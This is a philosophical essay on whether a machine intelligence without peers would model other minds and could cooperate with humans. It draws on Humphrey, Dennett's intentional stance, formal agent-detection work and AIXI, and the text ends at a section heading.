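# Would a machine intelligence model other minds, and could it cooperate with humans if it did not?

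## The argument and the terms it needs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, wishes and intentions, to oneself and others. People use it when they explain something, bargain or take a hint. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s, and researchers in several fields have since asked whether an intelligence with a history very different from that of humans would have it.

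One argument in this area reaches a strong conclusion about artificial intelligence. Most worries about advanced AI concern its goals: a capable machine might pursue ends that harm people. On this argument a machine could have harmless goals, or even helpful ones, and still fail to work with human beings, because it would never notice that they were trying to tell it something. The steps are these:

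1. Minds model other minds because they live among separate minds whose knowledge and aims differ from their own.
2. A machine intelligence might have no peers, or only copies that share its state.
3. Such a machine would lack the motive, or the material, to form individual representations of other agents.
4. To recognise a signal as a message, a receiver must represent a sender who means something by it.
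5. Instruction, bargaining and promising all require the receiver to recognise messages.

Conclusion: such a machine could not cooperate with humans, whatever its goals.

In this report, modelling a mind means representing another system's beliefs, aims or abilities in order to predict or deal with it. An individual representation is a part of a system's internal model that stands for one particular agent, separate from the rest of the world and from the system itself. Cooperation means acting together for a result that each side prefers to what it would get alone, whether they reach it by coordination, instruction or bargaining.

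No single published work seems to contain all five steps of the argument, which draws on several sources. The most similar arguments concern extraterrestrials. David Dunér (2014), in *Interstellar Intersubjectivity*, argued that any being able to exchange messages with humanity would need to share experiences with other minds and represent what they feel, want and believe. A receiver has to believe that a transmission has intentions behind it, so a being with no grasp of other minds could not communicate with us. This is close to premises 4 and 5. Dunér was fairly optimistic that aliens would meet this requirement, because advanced technology takes a complex society, and whoever owns an interstellar transmitter has therefore probably had long practice with other minds. This reasoning does not apply to a machine, which can have advanced technology simply because people built it.

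A similar conclusion also appears in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans* (Szocik and Abylkasymova, 2022). They imagined a superior intelligence that does not recognise humans as intelligent and so does not take their signals, mathematics or art for the work of intelligent beings. No means of communication would then work. But they attributed this failure to a different kind of intelligence, shaped by a different biology and social life, and not to a lack of peers. They also presented the failure as something to imagine and supported it with general remarks on how varied evolution can be. These remarks do more to show that the conclusion is conceivable than that it is likely.

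Marvin Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued instead that aliens should think in ways similar to ours and be able to converse with us, because every problem-solver faces the same limits of space, time and materials. He called his own arguments very weak and added the condition that the aliens must be motivated to cooperate. This condition also matters for machines, since a machine that thinks in similar ways to us might be able to understand people but have no reason to try.

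### Does mind modelling come from living among peers?

Premise 1 goes back to *The social function of intellect*, a 1976 paper on apes and monkeys in which Nicholas Humphrey asked what apes do with their intelligence. Apes reason impressively in the laboratory, but he knew of no chimpanzee in the wild that had used its full reasoning ability on a practical problem. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn to do this by trial and error or by copying an older animal. The gorillas he watched for two months had plenty of food, few predators and little to do.

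Humphrey answered that the hard problems come from other animals. On his reading, Robinson Crusoe's life became really difficult when Man Friday arrived. A group shelters its young and lets them learn from their elders, so each member gains by holding the group together, but it also gains by outmanoeuvring the others. It has to plan like a chess player, considering several possible replies to every move, and its opponents may change their tactics or even their goals during the game. Because those opponents belong to the same breeding community, any heritable gain in cleverness spreads and raises the standard for everyone, a process Humphrey called an evolutionary ratchet.

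Humphrey also inferred that because human thought developed for dealing with social partners, people apply it even where there is no partner. They bargain with nature through prayer and sacrifice, and a gambler who keeps losing on red goes on betting on red, as if the wheel would respond to persistence. A mind whose formative problems were all non-social might make the opposite mistake and treat people as if they were a natural process like the weather. Humphrey did not draw that conclusion, but it is roughly what premises 1 to 3 amount to.

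Humphrey admitted in a postscript that the social explanation was untested. It predicts that species with more complex societies will be more intelligent, but he noted two possible exceptions. Wolves may be less intelligent than their complex societies would predict, and orang-utans may be intelligent despite living in simpler ones. Biologists had no agreed way of measuring social complexity or intelligence. Humphrey proposed a laboratory test of social skill in which the animal's partner could be a computer-controlled robot. Dunér cites suggestive evidence from comparisons between species. Primates, dolphins and the crow family all have complex social lives, but they also all cope with very different environments and diets, so the comparison alone cannot show which of the two made them intelligent.

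Solitary animals are the clearest difficulty for the argument, because they suggest that social life is one of several routes to intelligence. Most octopuses live alone and hatch with no parent to teach them, yet they escape from closed jars and armour themselves with shells. In *Can a Robot Guess What You're Thinking?*, Thomas and Veldhuis count these skills as intelligence. *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts alone, can plan an attack on unsuspecting prey. Antikythera's *Generality* describes this as patient reasoning in many small steps by a very small brain, but allows that slow thought is especially valuable for bargaining, courtship and group planning.

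That result counts against Humphrey's thesis more than against the argument about machines, because premise 1 concerns mind modelling, which is narrower than intelligence. The octopus even gives premise 2 some support, since it is a capable animal that almost never interacts with its peers.

A different problem for premise 1 is that animals meet minds other than those of their peers. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) repeats the view that theory of mind began as a way of predicting predators, since an animal that can work out what a hunter sees and where it will go next knows how to hide. The paper only sketches this conjecture about the distant past, but prey do have a reason to predict their hunters, and hunters have the same reason to predict their prey. If "separate minds" in premise 1 means minds of one's own kind, the premise is probably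 false. If it means any other agents, the premise is more plausible, but premise 2 then gives the argument much less support, because a machine working among humans is surrounded by other agents even if few machines of its own kind exist.

### Two ambiguities in premise 3

The phrase "no individual representations" can describe the machine itself, since a program running as a thousand identical copies may not be an individual in the way a person is. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Francis Rhys Ward (2025) asks whether copies of a model would be separate people or the same person, but does not settle the question. The essay *do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology* holds that an AI does not need a self tied to one running instance, though it may acquire one because humans shape AI in their own image.

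The phrase can also mean that nothing in the machine's world model stands for particular persons. This is independent of whether the machine is itself an individual. An airline's booking system keeps a separate record for every passenger but is not an individual among individuals in any interesting sense. A single robot with one body and a firm boundary between itself and its surroundings could still represent a crowd only as a density to steer around. The absence of persons from the world model prevents the machine from recognizing a sender, which leads to premise 4. An argument that starts from the machine's odd identity therefore still has to explain why such a mind would leave *other* people out of its world model.

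We also need to distinguish motive from means. A machine lacks the motive to keep track of individuals if doing so would not help it do anything it does. It lacks the means if nothing in its construction or experience allows it to represent them. The distinction matters because a machine can acquire the motive later. Once people can switch it off or offer it something useful, a capable machine has a reason to tell them apart.

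A lack of means may not be permanent either. Humphrey describes a rhesus monkey named Helen whose visual cortex surgeons had removed. Over four years in a small cage, she recovered much visually guided behaviour but no three-dimensional vision. Five years after the operation, her keepers began taking her for walks in an open field, and within weeks her spatial vision, which the cage had been limiting, was almost perfect. One monkey with a primate's inherited brain proves little about software, but her case exposes an unstated assumption in premise 3. The conclusion follows only if the machine cannot form individual representations even after it has met people, and a solitary beginning does not establish that.

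### Predicting, attributing, recognising a message, caring

Premise 4 makes sense only if we distinguish several abilities. Suppose a woman stands beside a country road at night and waves her jacket at approaching cars because her friend is lying hurt in the ditch. One driver sees a moving figure, correctly judges that it will stay off the road, and keeps his speed. He has only predicted her behavior. Another thinks she wants to shake the rain out of her jacket. He attributes a wish to her, though the wrong one, and doesn't realize that the waving has anything to do with him. A third understands that she is asking him to stop, but drives on. A fourth stops because he feels for the injured friend.

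Each driver has an ability that the one before him did not use. A later ability does not always require the earlier ones, since a parent cares about a sleeping baby who is sending no message. But arguments about machines often confuse one ability with another. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Sympathetic Minds" concerns an AI that predicts people without sympathising with them, and such an AI might understand every request it refused.

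Prediction and attribution are the hardest pair to tell apart by observing behavior. To test whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, David Premack and Guy Woodruff (1978) showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah four short videotapes of a person in a cage struggling to get at bananas. After each tape, while the trainer was out of the room, she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She was right on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem that involved moving heavy cement blocks.

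Premack and Woodruff ruled out simple matching of objects between tape and photograph, which left three explanations for Sarah's choices. She might have picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence of events, which is prediction by association. She might have attributed to the actor a desire for the banana and knowledge of how to reach it, which is theory of mind and the explanation they favoured. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do there. They called this empathy, and this report uses the word in the same sense, to mean predicting another mind by running one's own in its place. They conceded that the experiment could not decide between the three. It is still evidence against a narrow premise 1, because the actor was human and their definition of theory of mind explicitly covers attribution to other species.

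Twenty years later Cecilia Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, reviewed the research that followed and found no substantial progress towards showing that apes have concepts such as "want" and "know". A computer simulation that Thomas and Veldhuis describe supports her caution. A neural network played a subordinate chimpanzee that had to take a banana without provoking a dominant rival. It received the positions of the food and the rival, and the direction the rival was facing. When everything was in fixed places, it learned to eat exactly when the rival was not looking. Real subordinate chimpanzees do much the same, yet the network's behaviour can be explained without assuming that it has a concept of seeing.

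Psychologists devised the false-belief test to avoid this problem. In its best-known form, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it when she returns. Sally's belief has to be false because, if it were true, the child could predict where she would look just from knowing where the marble is. Most three-year-olds say she will look in the box, and most five-year-olds correctly say the basket. Crude empathy also fails the test, since someone who imagines himself in Sally's place but keeps everything he knows will also choose the box.

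The test also shows that mind modelling consists of separable abilities. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but there was no evidence at the time that they understood false beliefs. A machine might also have some of these abilities without the others, so premise 3 may be true of some and false of others.

Recognising a message takes something further. On the philosopher Paul Grice's definition, as Ward gives it, a speaker means something when she intends the audience to recognise that she intends it to respond in some way. The woman on the verge wants the driver to stop, and she wants him to see that she wants it. In Grice's account, this recognition is also meant to be part of the driver's reason for stopping. If she had dragged a log across the road instead, the car would still have stopped, but she would have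 told the driver nothing. The log would stop even a driver who had no idea that anyone put it there. Premise 4 is in effect the claim that a machine without individual representations can be stopped by a log but not by waving. Ward accepts the underlying point and treats theory of mind as a precondition of linguistic communication. Ants exchange signals without it, however, and it is an open question how much of what people call communication meets Grice's standard.

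### Does cooperation need messages?

Premise 5 looks like the safest of the five, and a weaker version of it is common in work on human–machine collaboration. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (2019), for example, holds that each side needs to form a model of the other. Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025), in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, point to evidence that groups of people perform better when their members are good at inferring others' mental states. They also describe S#, a program that plays repeated games with people and with other machines and cooperates about as well as people do with one another. Much of its success came from "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, which significantly raised mutual cooperation. This is evidence that messages help, but it doesn't show that cooperation is impossible without them.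 Harré and colleagues also stress that ants and neurons achieve intricate coordination although no single ant or neuron is aware of what the others are doing.

Nick Chater (2023) argues in *How could we make a social robot?* that people can settle on a bargain by working out what they would agree to if they discussed it, and that layers of such bargains can produce conventions, including those of language. If so, at least some bargains come before any shared code for messages, and premise 5 has the order wrong for them. Even so, a machine with no representation of the other party could not make these unspoken bargains, because each party has to work out what the other would accept.

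So the premises need testing separately. Hive minds and the many copies of a single AI model test premise 2. Premise 3 needs several cases. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's imagined Martians, who predict people by physics alone, bear on whether a good enough predictor has any use for the idea of a mind. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, tests the means, because it treats its whole world as one program with no obvious place for persons. The paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that cares only about making paperclips, tests the motive. Software agents that learn to cook together in a video game, with only copies of themselves as partners, test premises 2 and 3 experimentally. Ants and chimpanzees test premises 4 and 5, because ants cooperate using signals that no ant means in Grice's sense, and chimpanzees can miss a helpful signal from a human. Assistance games, a mathematical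 framework in which a machine must learn its goal from what a human does, test whether designers can supply the motive that premise 3 assumes is missing and get the machine to read behaviour as premise 4 requires. Language models test the claim about material, since they learn from text that many separate people wrote for one another.

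## Dennett's Martians: can a perfect predictor do without the idea of a mind?

A machine that deals with people has to predict them, and people are much easier to predict if one treats them as having minds. The machine therefore has a reason to form the representations that premise 3 assumes it would lack. The strength of that reason depends on how well the machine can predict people by other means. A machine that could follow every particle in a human body might have no use for the idea of a belief.

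In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) discussed a perfect predictor while defending a theory of what belief is. He began with three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. That assumption fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and they then have to go back to physics. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. Someone using it works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and what it has had the chance to learn, and then what it ought to want. They predict that the agent will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

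On this theory, any system is a believer if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, including some that one could not already make without it. One could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excluded the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit.

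### The predicting contest

The Martians come from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose that beings far more intelligent than us understood people as completely as an engineer understands a thermostat. They would see Wall Street as clouds of particles, and they could calculate days ahead which ink marks would record the closing Dow Jones average. They would never need to treat anybody as having beliefs. It then seems that people have beliefs only from the viewpoint of observers as limited as people are.

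Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been the same. In all these cases, somebody ordered 500 shares. Martians who do not see this miss a real pattern, however accurate their predictions are.

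He then imagined a contest in which a Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She says hello to her husband, repeats that he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating an enormous number of interactions, including the car slowing down at a junction five miles away and so avoiding a collision. The Earthling knows nothing of that junction, so his success looks like magic to the Martian.

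An audience member at Oxford objected that the Martian could include the Earthling in his calculations and so foresee the Earthling's prediction. Dennett accepted this but thought the Martian would still be baffled to see a piece of machinery produce a true sentence about a car when it had almost none of the information he had needed.

The Earthling wins with so little effort because he overhears a conversation and takes Mrs Gardner's words as evidence of what her husband has told her and what he intends to do. The contest therefore shows the value of attributing beliefs, and also that a limited predictor that understood human speech would have a large advantage over one that treated it as noise, even if nobody spoke to the machine directly.

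### Would a machine without peers have the concept?

Dennett noticed a flaw in his own story. A Martian who bets against an Earthling already treats him as someone who has opinions and wants to win, so it is odd that the Martian sees no minds in other humans. One way to fix this is to have the Earthling learn the Martian language and disguise himself as a Martian. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) describes this as a kind of Turing test. In either version, the Martians might not apply the concept of a mind to us, but they must have it, because, as Dennett writes, "if they observe, theorize, predict, communicate, they view themselves as intentional systems."

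Dennett claimed that an intelligent being must take the intentional stance at least towards itself, and also towards its fellows if it wants, for instance, to learn what they know. He gave little argument for this in the text, but cited the philosopher Stuart Hampshire in support. In a footnote he asked whether there might be intelligent beings with no use for communicating, predicting or observing, and answered that he could not see why we would call them intelligent.

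The part about fellows does not apply to a machine without peers. It has nobody of its own kind to learn from, and a human visitor has nobody to disguise himself as. The footnote doesn't extend the argument to such a machine, because it could observe and predict a great deal without ever communicating. It would be strange to deny that this machine was intelligent.

The remaining claim is that a predictor must see itself as having beliefs. It needs something like beliefs, but it does not obviously need to represent them as beliefs. Dennett was willing to say that a chess computer knows a line of play would lose it a rook, though such a computer need not have any view of itself. The claim is more plausible for a machine that has to plan around its own ignorance. If it decides to check a measurement before acting, or leaves itself a note because it would otherwise act on old information tomorrow,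 it has to distinguish how things are from how it takes them to be. Children make the same distinction about somebody else when they pass the false-belief test, and a machine could plausibly learn it from its own mistakes.

If so, a solitary machine could have some of what it lacks according to premise 3. It could use empathy to get from its own beliefs to the idea of someone else's. But having that idea doesn't give it a reason to apply it to people, and on Dennett's account even the Martians might never do so.

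### Limited and unlimited computing power

An obvious objection is that a predictor with unlimited computing power would lose nothing by ignoring minds. If a Martian can calculate what follows from the broker's finger movements, he can also calculate what would have followed from different ones. He can replace the telephone or the broker and find that the market behaves the same each time. He may have no short way of saying what these cases have in common, but he doesn't need one if he never has to save effort. Perhaps he doesn't understand the market. That understanding would matter to a philosopher of science, but a machine that only needs the predictions has no reason to seek it.

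The best reply is that real predictors have to save effort. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counted a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Listing a picture of 900 black and white dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars with a few errors, describing the bars and listing the errors takes far fewer. A predictor can also ignore the errors and accept some mistakes. Dennett imagined two gamblers, one using a simple pattern with many errors and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both can get rich, and the simple pattern may pay better because it is quicker to use.

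His main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. But some groups of cells, such as the five-cell "glider", move across the grid as if they were objects, and a vast arrangement of them can form a computer that plays chess. An observer who recognises the chess player can work out its likely next move in his head, while one who doesn't would have to calculate trillions of cells over a few hundred thousand ticks.

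Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar contrast in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They trained neural networks to predict a simple grid world called rule 54 many steps ahead. One kind of network could work through the intermediate states, much as the Martian would, while the other had to predict the final state directly. When computing power was scarce, the direct network did better, apparently by learning which patterns move through the grid and what happens when they collide. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, probably because it had learned the simple underlying rule and had enough computing power to run it.

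So enough computing power can remove the need for higher-level objects, as the objection claims. But Finzi and colleagues think this is uncommon. They expect that more computing power will usually reveal more structure in natural data. They also think that simulating such data from the basic laws of physics would probably take more computation than any physically possible observer could perform. If they are right, even a very advanced machine will need shortcuts to predict people.

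But those shortcuts need not involve individual minds. Dennett borrowed an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which a bird that eats insects tracks them one at a time, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. A machine that forecasts a city's electricity demand is like the anteater, because it needs only the total. A machine has a reason to represent individuals when its results depend on what a particular person does, such as when it bargains with her or carries out her instructions.

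### Calculating whether something is an agent

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal, predicting that it will do what achieves the goal. The device description is better for a falling stone, because wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. For the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a device description is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the goal of winning at Go is easy to state.

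The observer starts by giving "agent" and "device" equal probability, then divides each half among particular goals or rules. Every candidate assigns a probability to each step the system takes, and the product of those probabilities is the candidate's likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods by their prior weights gives one number for all the agents, A, and another for all the devices, D. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

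A / (A + D).

The agents do not have to be perfect. The calculation allows them to take some actions that are not the best for their goals.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device could respond only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different fixed rules. In the table, a lower score means a better prediction, and each one-point difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

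| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned when it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changed its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
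| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The direct path gives odds of roughly 940 to 1 for "agent". The slow route to the blue balloon also counts as goal-directed, because that balloon was hard to reach and something following a simple reactive rule would probably not have reached it. The change of target counts as agency only if the observer allows for occasional changes of mind. With one fixed goal, the agent score was 92.1 and the device description scored better.

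The result for wall-following is less informative than it looks, because the observer's list of goals contained only balloons and left out the possibility that the triangle wants to avoid walls. The experimenters had also supplied the category of agent, so their results show why an observer that already has this category would use it, but not how a machine would acquire it.

The following numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. Suppose "device" and "agent" each start with a probability of one half, and the agent's half is spread evenly over 100 possible goals. Each observed step has a probability of 0.25 if the system is a device and 0.9 if it is an agent with one particular goal. That goal starts out 100 times less likely than "device", but each step multiplies its odds by 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. After five steps the odds are

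3.6⁵ / 100 ≈ 6 to 1

in favour of the goal. It takes the lead at the fourth step. If there were a million possible goals instead of 100, it would take the lead at the eleventh.

This is a small example of the motive from compression. Singling out one goal from many takes extra information, but the goal then improves every later prediction. If a Martian's physics already gives each step a probability of 1, however, the agent description predicts each step slightly worse than the physics does, so it never makes up for the information needed to specify the goal.

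Orseau and colleagues identified a general version of this problem. If computing time carries no penalty, the possible devices include a program that can imitate any agent, so a device description need be at most a fixed amount longer than an agent description. They suggested penalizing devices for computing time. But if agents can still plan without penalty, everything may start to look like an agent, so they also proposed an extra penalty on goals. They accepted that the answer therefore depends partly on what the observer can compute and what it assumes at the start.

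### Testing an agent by changing its world

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that this method uses only a system's actual behaviour. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water as well as an agent that wanted to block it, but only the agent would try something else if the pipe were wider. They also pointed out that compression does not help when a system makes only one simple choice, because its behaviour already has about the shortest possible description.

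They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left 30%. The experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, its earlier choice depended on where the cheese was.

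A further test separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that a procedure built from such tests correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agents can learn about each change and respond optimally to it.

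A thermostat is not an agent by this test, because it would not adapt if somebody made the heater cool the room instead. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy usually doesn't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

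For a machine trying to predict people, this approach gives another reason to represent goals. Knowing that the mouse wants cheese helps predict what it will do after the cheese moves, but a record of it always going right does not. The test also requires the subject to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues noted that this is easy with humans because one can tell them. A machine that could not communicate with people would have to let them discover the change, as the mouse does.

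### Can anything be interpreted as an agent?

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask the more basic question of what it would mean to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, without deciding whether it really is one. They start from a full description of how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. An interpretation then attributes to the system a belief about what environment it is in and a goal it is trying to achieve there. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of achieving that goal at least once.

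McGregor and colleagues proved that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For every deterministic system, there is even an interpretation on which its actual behaviour is the *only* best behaviour, because one can always say the system believes that doing anything else would end all hope of success. A rock in a pipe, for example, can be interpreted as an agent that believes it must never move. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to the method of Orseau and colleagues. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way even in principle.

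This is a good argument against a sharp boundary based on behaviour alone, but a much weaker one against the usefulness of the intentional stance. Attributing to the rock a belief that it must do exactly what it does is no shorter than describing what it does, which was also the problem with Dennett's lectern. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet show which interpretations are better, and they doubt that such contrived beliefs would often help to explain a real agent. They suspect that the answer lies in limits on reasoning, which the reply to the Martian objection also pointed to.

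The "as-if" view also creates a problem for the intervention test. The rock fails the test because it doesn't adapt when the pipe gets wider, but a rock that "believed" it must never move would have no reason to adapt. Requiring an agent to be aware of the change doesn't avoid the problem, because deciding whether the rock is aware of it already involves deciding what the rock believes. This is rarely a practical problem with mice and people, because we have plenty of independent evidence about what they can see and learn.

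*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour can mislead us about what is happening inside a system, so we need to examine its mechanisms. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly argues that predicting a system by the intentional stance does not reveal what causes its actions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) is more favourable to Dennett and treats the usefulness of ascribing agency as at least good evidence that the agency is real. Whichever view is correct, a machine could benefit from treating people as agents, much as the Earthling could win his contest without a theory of what beliefs are.

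### Detecting an agent is not recognising a message

A machine of limited power therefore has a reason to model human goals and beliefs as a form of compression, at least when the behaviour of particular people matters to it. This counts against premise 3, even if the machine has no peers. But premise 4 concerns messages, and a machine could detect agents very well without recognising that any of them was trying to tell it something.

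Suppose the triangle in the grid world moved back and forth to show the observer where the exit was. The observer can consider only the four balloons as possible goals, so it would probably classify the triangle as a device or a very inefficient agent. To understand the movement as a message, it would need to consider a goal that involves the observer itself, namely that the triangle wants the observer to notice something and to notice that the triangle wants this. The formal methods above allow for such a goal, but none of them includes it.

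Overheard speech might lead a machine partway to modelling other minds. Dennett called a person's freely given word the best evidence of what they want, so a limited predictor has good reason to learn what people's words reveal about their plans. The Earthling used Mrs Gardner's telephone call in this way. But she was not talking to him, and he could make his prediction without asking whether anyone meant him to hear the call.

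## AIXI: an agent whose whole world is one program

Treating people as agents saves computing power, but AIXI, the mathematically defined ideal agent, does not need to save any. Its inventor, Hutter (2012), argues in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI solves the problem of AI in theory. AIXI is also the clearest formal example of the machine that premise 3 describes. Its definition treats everything outside the agent as one unknown program and does not distinguish a person from a chair.

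### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI deals with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. The rule for the action in cycle k is:

```
a_k = arg max  Σ    ...  max  Σ     [r_k + ... + r_m]  Σ  2^(-ℓ(q))
        a_k  o_k r_k     a_m  o_m r_m                  q

where q runs over all programs with U(q, a_1...a_m) = o_1 r_1 ... o_m r_m
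```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a_k | The action in cycle k |
| o_k, r_k | The observation and the reward that follow it |
| m | The last cycle of the agent's life |
| q | A program that might be the environment |
| U | A universal computer, which can run any program |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program that reproduces the agent's history so far and then continues with a particular future. Each program has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so one extra bit halves the weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future. The alternating "max" and "Σ" cover the rest of the agent's life, with each "max" selecting the best action at one of the agent's turns and each "Σ" averaging over the environment's possible responses. AIXI learns by dropping every program that contradicts what it has observed.

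Suppose a robot running AIXI has only two programs left that fit its experience, and somebody offers to charge its battery if it carries a box upstairs. In one program, 40 bits long, carrying the box after hearing sounds like these brings a reward of 1. In the other, 42 bits long, it brings no reward. Carrying the box subtracts 0.1 from the reward in both programs. The shorter program has four times the weight, which gives it a probability of 0.8, so the expected gain from carrying the box is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The robot therefore carries the box. If the reward arrives, the robot discards the longer program.

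No computer can run AIXI exactly. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Hutter describes an approximation that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a small version of poker without being given the rules. In poker, the opponent's bets are part of the environment, like the deal of the cards.

### How well AIXI would predict people

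The weighting of programs comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Solomonoff found an optimal way to predict data from any source whose probabilities a computer can calculate. People meet this condition if a computer could in principle simulate them and their surroundings, which is a common but unproven assumption.

To see why the method works, suppose the true environment is a program of ℓ bits that involves no chance, and the predictor forecasts one yes-or-no observation at a time. The true program starts with at least a 2^(−ℓ) share of the total weight. Whenever the predictor puts more than half the weight on the wrong answer, the programs that gave that answer drop out, and the true program's share at least doubles. A share cannot exceed 1, so the predictor can make at most ℓ such mistakes, however long it runs. The general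 result also covers environments that involve chance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states that the total prediction loss is at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the true environment. With Solomonoff's weights, log(1/w) is proportional to the length of the shortest program for that environment.

So AIXI would eventually predict people well without being told what a person is, but it might not do so quickly. If the shortest program for a world with people in it were a billion bits long, the bound would allow a billion mistakes. Hutter notes that AIXI starts with essentially no knowledge of our world and would need a teacher at first to keep it from running out of battery.

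The bound also covers only what AIXI experiences. If AIXI never answers when people speak to it, the bound doesn't cover what would happen if it did.

### Would any part of the program stand for a person?

AIXI compares programs only by their length and output. Hutter writes that "any ontology is implicit in these programs", meaning that the kinds of things AIXI takes the world to contain appear only in how the programs work.

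Two different programs could both generate the scene in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. One contains the laws of physics and a starting arrangement of matter, and calculates everything from there. The other keeps a record of what each person believes and wants, and uses it to predict what they will do. If their outputs always agree, AIXI distinguishes between them only by giving the shorter one more weight. Nobody knows which kind would be shorter. But because the weighting penalises length and not running time, a short set of physical laws that takes an immense time to run could outweigh a longer program that uses beliefs as a shortcut. AIXI would then predict people much as Dennett's Martians do. Mrs Gardner would be a pattern that somebody could find in the calculation, like a glider in the Game of Life, but no separate part of the program would stand for her.

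There may not be a single winning program. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) distinguishes making the best prediction, which Solomonoff's method does with a mixture of hypotheses, from identifying one hypothesis that explains the data. Some programs in the mixture might keep a record of Mrs Gardner, and others might not.

AIXI therefore shows that a very good predictor may lack individual representations, as premise 3 states. But it also counts against premises 4 and 5. The robot accepted an offer and could keep its side of the bargain, although neither of its programs had to represent anyone as making an offer. Hutter reports a proof that AIXI would learn from an informative teacher. AIXI would also stop for the woman waving her jacket if its experience implied that driving on leads to less reward, without having to recognise that she means anything in Grice's sense.

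AIXI would learn to handle new sentences, not just the sounds it has already heard paired with rewards. The total number of mistakes it can make is limited, so it could not go on misjudging what follows new sentences. The programs that remain must therefore handle new sentences about as well as the true environment allows, whatever goes on inside them. So either instruction and bargaining don't require recognising messages, or "recognising a message" has to mean something weaker than Grice meant. This conclusion depends on unlimited computing power, however. For a real machine, modelling speakers may be the way to get the same results with the least computation.

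### Why AIXI cannot model its equal

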